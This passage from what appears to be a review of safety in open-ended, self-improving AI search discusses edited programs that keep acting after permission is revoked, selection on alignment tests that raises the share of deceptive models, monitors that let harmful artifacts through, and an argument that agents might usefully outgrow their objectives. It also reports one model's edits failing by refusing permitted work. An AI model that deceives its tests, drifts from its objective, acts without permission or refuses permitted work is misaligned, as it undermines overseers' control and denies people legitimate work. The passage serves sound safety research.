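Their programs carry out protected actions, such as publishing a file, and must first check that they have permission. The original program checks every time, which is slow, so language models edited it to make it faster. A typical edit stores the result and checks again only when the access token's version number changes. This version passed every test. The researchers then introduced delegated permission, which someone further up the chain can revoke without changing the local version number. A program that relied on the stored result would keep acting after its permission was revoked.

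Three language models each produced 24 histories of edits. When the new rule took effect, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to fail by refusing permitted work, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. The original program also remained correct in every history.

The researchers then compared ways of continuing from these programs, varying whether a program had to pass the new tests to become the parent for the next edit and whether it had to pass them to be used. The table gives the number of unsafe programs in use after six more generations.

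| Tests for the parent | Tests for the program in use | Unsafe, main tests | Unsafe, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| New | Old | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Old | New | 0 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
| New | New | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Checking only the parents did not change which program was running. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents and maintaining its archive. Old scores kept an unsafe program ranked first in 22 of 48 histories, although each of those archives already held a correct program. Rescoring the archive removed all the failures on the main tests, but 5 of the 48 programs still failed independent tests that combined events in new ways, and 3 of those 5 acted without permission.

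The researchers designed the new rule to break a plausible shortcut, so these figures show that a valid check can stop being valid, but not how often this happens. They also knew when the rule changed, while an operator who doesn't know would have no reason to rerun the tests at that point.

### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended systems face a structural trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must make the third worse. They illustrate it with OpenClaw, which reportedly gained over 300,000 users and 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its skill registry.

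The illustration is weak because it has no comparison. A large collection of software that grew slowly might contain as many vulnerabilities. The claim is also false in general. The machine with the coin could toss twice a second and add or subtract 5, making it faster and more surprising but no less safe.

A narrower version of the claim is convincing when somebody has to review each artifact. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for reviews. It can review 80 familiar designs at half an hour each, or 20 unfamiliar ones at two hours each. If the system produces 80 unfamiliar designs a week, the team has to slow it down, ask for less novelty, or let 60 designs through unreviewed. Faster checking relaxes this limit. For example, anyone can verify AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication algorithm with algebra, however strange the search that found it. The trade-off therefore comes from the time review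 takes, which differs between fields and can fall.

Sheth and colleagues sensibly recommend that designers decide on the balance openly, accepting more risk in art or games than in drug discovery. This recommendation doesn't depend on the general law.

### The analogy with evolution

Ecoffet and colleagues argue from the history of human values that drift need not be a loss. They add a third level, *agent incentives*, to the ideal objective in the experimenter's mind and the explicit incentives that drive the search. Agent incentives are the goals that the products of the search come to pursue if they can learn. In biology, the explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, while people want food, sex and company. These desires once served reproduction but can stop serving it. In rich countries, for example, more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

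Ecoffet and colleagues ask what would follow if evolution's ideal objective had been to produce beneficial intelligence. On that view, the gap between the second and third levels was fortunate. Reason helped people survive, and they later used it to examine their own desires and to value justice, art and love for their own sake. A society that ruthlessly maximized reproduction would have eliminated most of this as waste. An agent held strictly to a slightly wrong objective might do something similar, so a designer might prefer agents that can outgrow their objective.

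One objection is that an agent that departs from its incentives may end up with any values. Ecoffet and colleagues discuss the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent of any ability could pursue almost any goal. If it holds, intelligence alone won't lead an agent to pursue justice rather than make paperclips. They also mention moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. If it is correct, capable agents might reason their way to the same values as people, but philosophers still dispute it, and an agent could recognize a moral truth without caring about it.

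Another problem with the evidence is that the people who judge that human values turned out well hold those values themselves. Any species that had drifted away from reproduction and could reflect on it might be equally pleased with the result. The designer of an open-ended system is also in evolution's position rather than ours, since the system's products would leave behind the designer's incentive. Sheth and colleagues use the same history as a warning, citing the human taste for sugar.

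Past attempts at breeding and releasing animals offer evidence about whether people can steer such a process. Breeding wolves for docility led to dogs, and experimenters bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues weigh the successes and failures and draw no firm conclusion.

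The successes and failures differ in how much control people kept over breeding. A fox breeder keeps the animals in cages, looks at every generation, and selects directly for the desired trait. After the toads were released, nobody chose which ones would breed, and nobody could call them back. An open-ended search in a sandbox, with a person selecting the parents, is closer to the foxes, and self-modifying agents on the open internet are closer to the toads. But four well-known cases can't establish how often either approach works. Tameness is also unusually easy to judge, because a breeder can see how a fox reacts to a hand, and the fox has little opportunity to learn what the breeder is testing.

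### Selecting on an alignment test

An alignment test can become less useful when developers select models based on its results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous flaw, and a test catches 90 of them while passing all the sound ones. If the developer discards those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 models are flawed, or 1.1%. If the developer instead retrains each of the 90 until it passes, and retraining is as likely to hide the flaw as to remove it, about 45 of them will still be flawed. That leaves about 55 flawed models among the 1,000, fewer than the original 100, but every model now passes, so running the same test again can't find the flawed ones.

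Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, explores this process with a population of simulated models, each of which is a set of "beliefs". Every belief has an alignment signal, which the test can detect, and a true value, which it can't. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value negative. Models with better signals leave more descendants. If the two quantities follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

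1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

This is 25% when the signal is uncorrelated with true value, about 10% when the correlation is 0.8, and zero when the correlation is perfect. With no correlation, selection raised the deceptive share to about 35% on average.

In a second version, beliefs come from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs, the final share of deceptive beliefs was about 32%. The 10% counts only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, but the 32% counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, including some from the neutral cluster. Part of the difference may therefore have existed before selection began.

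The simulation only modestly supports the idea that stronger selection does more damage. Without mutation, the strength of selection barely affected the final share of deceptive beliefs. With mutation, stronger selection greatly raised the test score but lowered average true value only from −0.058 to −0.083.

Eicher also tried to improve the testing. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when done on its own. An evaluator that gradually got better at detecting true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Combining both with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no significant change in test scores. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary. The simulation also assumes that the evaluator improves, which is the hardest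 part to achieve in practice.

### Remedies and their costs

A minimal criterion for safety would let a candidate reproduce only if it passed a safety test, much as mazes and their solvers must meet a condition to reproduce in minimal criterion coevolution. This would discard unsafe candidates that might have been stepping stones to safe ones. The experiment on permissions suggests a way to discard fewer of them. When Zhang and colleagues applied the new tests only to the program in use, unsafe programs could still serve as parents, yet none of the programs in use failed the main tests.

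Such a system also needs a rule for when nothing passes. A common choice is to keep the current program, which leaves a known failure running. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with going back to the original program, using the same failed programs and proposed repairs for both. In the 14 cases where every candidate failed, keeping the current program never restored safety, while going back to the original always did. Going back works only if some earlier version still passes, and otherwise the system has to pause. A separate study followed initially correct programs for 12 generations and tried two methods, full testing and returning to earlier versions that still passed. Each ended with fully correct programs that used, on average, over 43% fewer resources to run than the original. That figure leaves out the resources used for testing, so checking a program that runs only a few times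 may use more than it saves.

Sheth and colleagues also suggest limiting how much an artifact may differ from the previous one or from behavior already known to be safe. A limit on each step slows change but doesn't bound the total. If the displayed number may move by at most 1 per step, it can still be 10,000 away from where it started after 10,000 steps. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists a related open problem, which is to determine which safety properties survive a series of individually approved updates. A limit on the total distance from safe behavior does set a bound, but a search that respects it will eventually have little new to find. Both limits also depend on a measure of distance that tracks harm. The size of an edit may not, because a small edit to an instruction can reverse its meaning.

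Human selection avoids some of these problems, since a person can object to something nobody listed in advance, but it is slow, as the experiments with pictures and mazes showed. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to do most of the selecting, which reduces the human effort but brings back a proxy that the search can exploit. Sheth and colleagues describe a layered system in which lightweight monitors check everything and pass on suspicious cases. Suppose 1,000 of a million artifacts are harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. People then have to review about 10,900 artifacts, and 50 harmful ones get through. A search that breeds from whatever gets through will then produce more of the kinds of harmful artifacts that the monitor misses.

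Judges that evolve with the system could learn to recognize new kinds of failure. Reward systems that rewrite themselves during training already do something similar. But a judge that learns from the system's outputs may come to accept them. Gong and colleagues recommend rescoring saved versions of the system whenever the judge changes, and keeping one fixed judge to compare successive versions. The fixed judge becomes less useful over time because it doesn't cover failures that nobody knew about when it was made. Designers who want to compare versions and also catch new failures therefore have to maintain and run several generations of judges.

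Diversity search can help with this coverage, since researchers also use it to find faults in models by generating many kinds of difficult input.

### Fork-and-rerun experiments

How much this matters for a given system can partly be tested. Ecoffet and colleagues propose running an open-ended search for a fixed time, copying its complete state, and letting the copies continue with different random numbers. The more similar the copies' outcomes are, the more the early state determines what follows, and the more useful a check at that point is for predicting it.

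The same design could test an alignment check directly. Researchers would apply the check when they make the copies, let each copy run on, and then examine the results with more thorough tests. Even if all of 20 copies stay safe, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level. Testing for a rare disaster would require far more copies, and each copy takes as much computation as continuing the original run.

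Gong and colleagues add a comparison that separates the effects of self-improvement from everything else. One copy keeps updating itself, while in the other some channel of change, such as writing to memory, is frozen. The effect after h steps is

Γ = E[g(updating copy) − g(frozen copy)],

where g is a measure of safety or risk that the same outside evaluator applies to both. A difference in risk would then point to the updates, provided that the copies faced the same tasks. The studies of memory and self-training in agents mostly lacked a control of this kind.

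They also propose measuring whether selection itself favors risky changes. For a set of candidates with risk rᵢ, let qᵢ be each candidate's share of the proposals and pᵢ its share after selection. The shift in risk is

(sum of pᵢ × rᵢ) − (sum of qᵢ × rᵢ).

Suppose a system proposes two updates, one with a harmful-action rate of 10% and the other with a rate of 30%. A selection rule that always picks the second raises the risk 10 percentage points above the average of 20%. To calculate this increase, researchers must keep and test the rejected candidates, which many systems discard.

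Zhang and colleagues have already used forks to study repair. They started from 42 programs that had become unsafe and continued each one in two branches. In the first, a language model edited the failed program, and in the second, it edited the original correct one. Both branches had the same tests and information about failures. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe in the first branch and one in the second. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, and stronger editors repaired more of the failures from either starting point. The experiment shows that such forks are practical for small programs, though its tasks, editors and rules were much simpler than those of an open-ended system.

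In all these experiments, the search discovers a harmful artifact by producing it. That is acceptable in a simulation but not for a robot that could injure someone. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore suggest a benchmark in which a search must find as much as possible without ever trying certain things. In the simplest version, the search would have to discover as many new behaviors for a maze robot as it can, and it would fail the first time it tested a robot that hit a wall.
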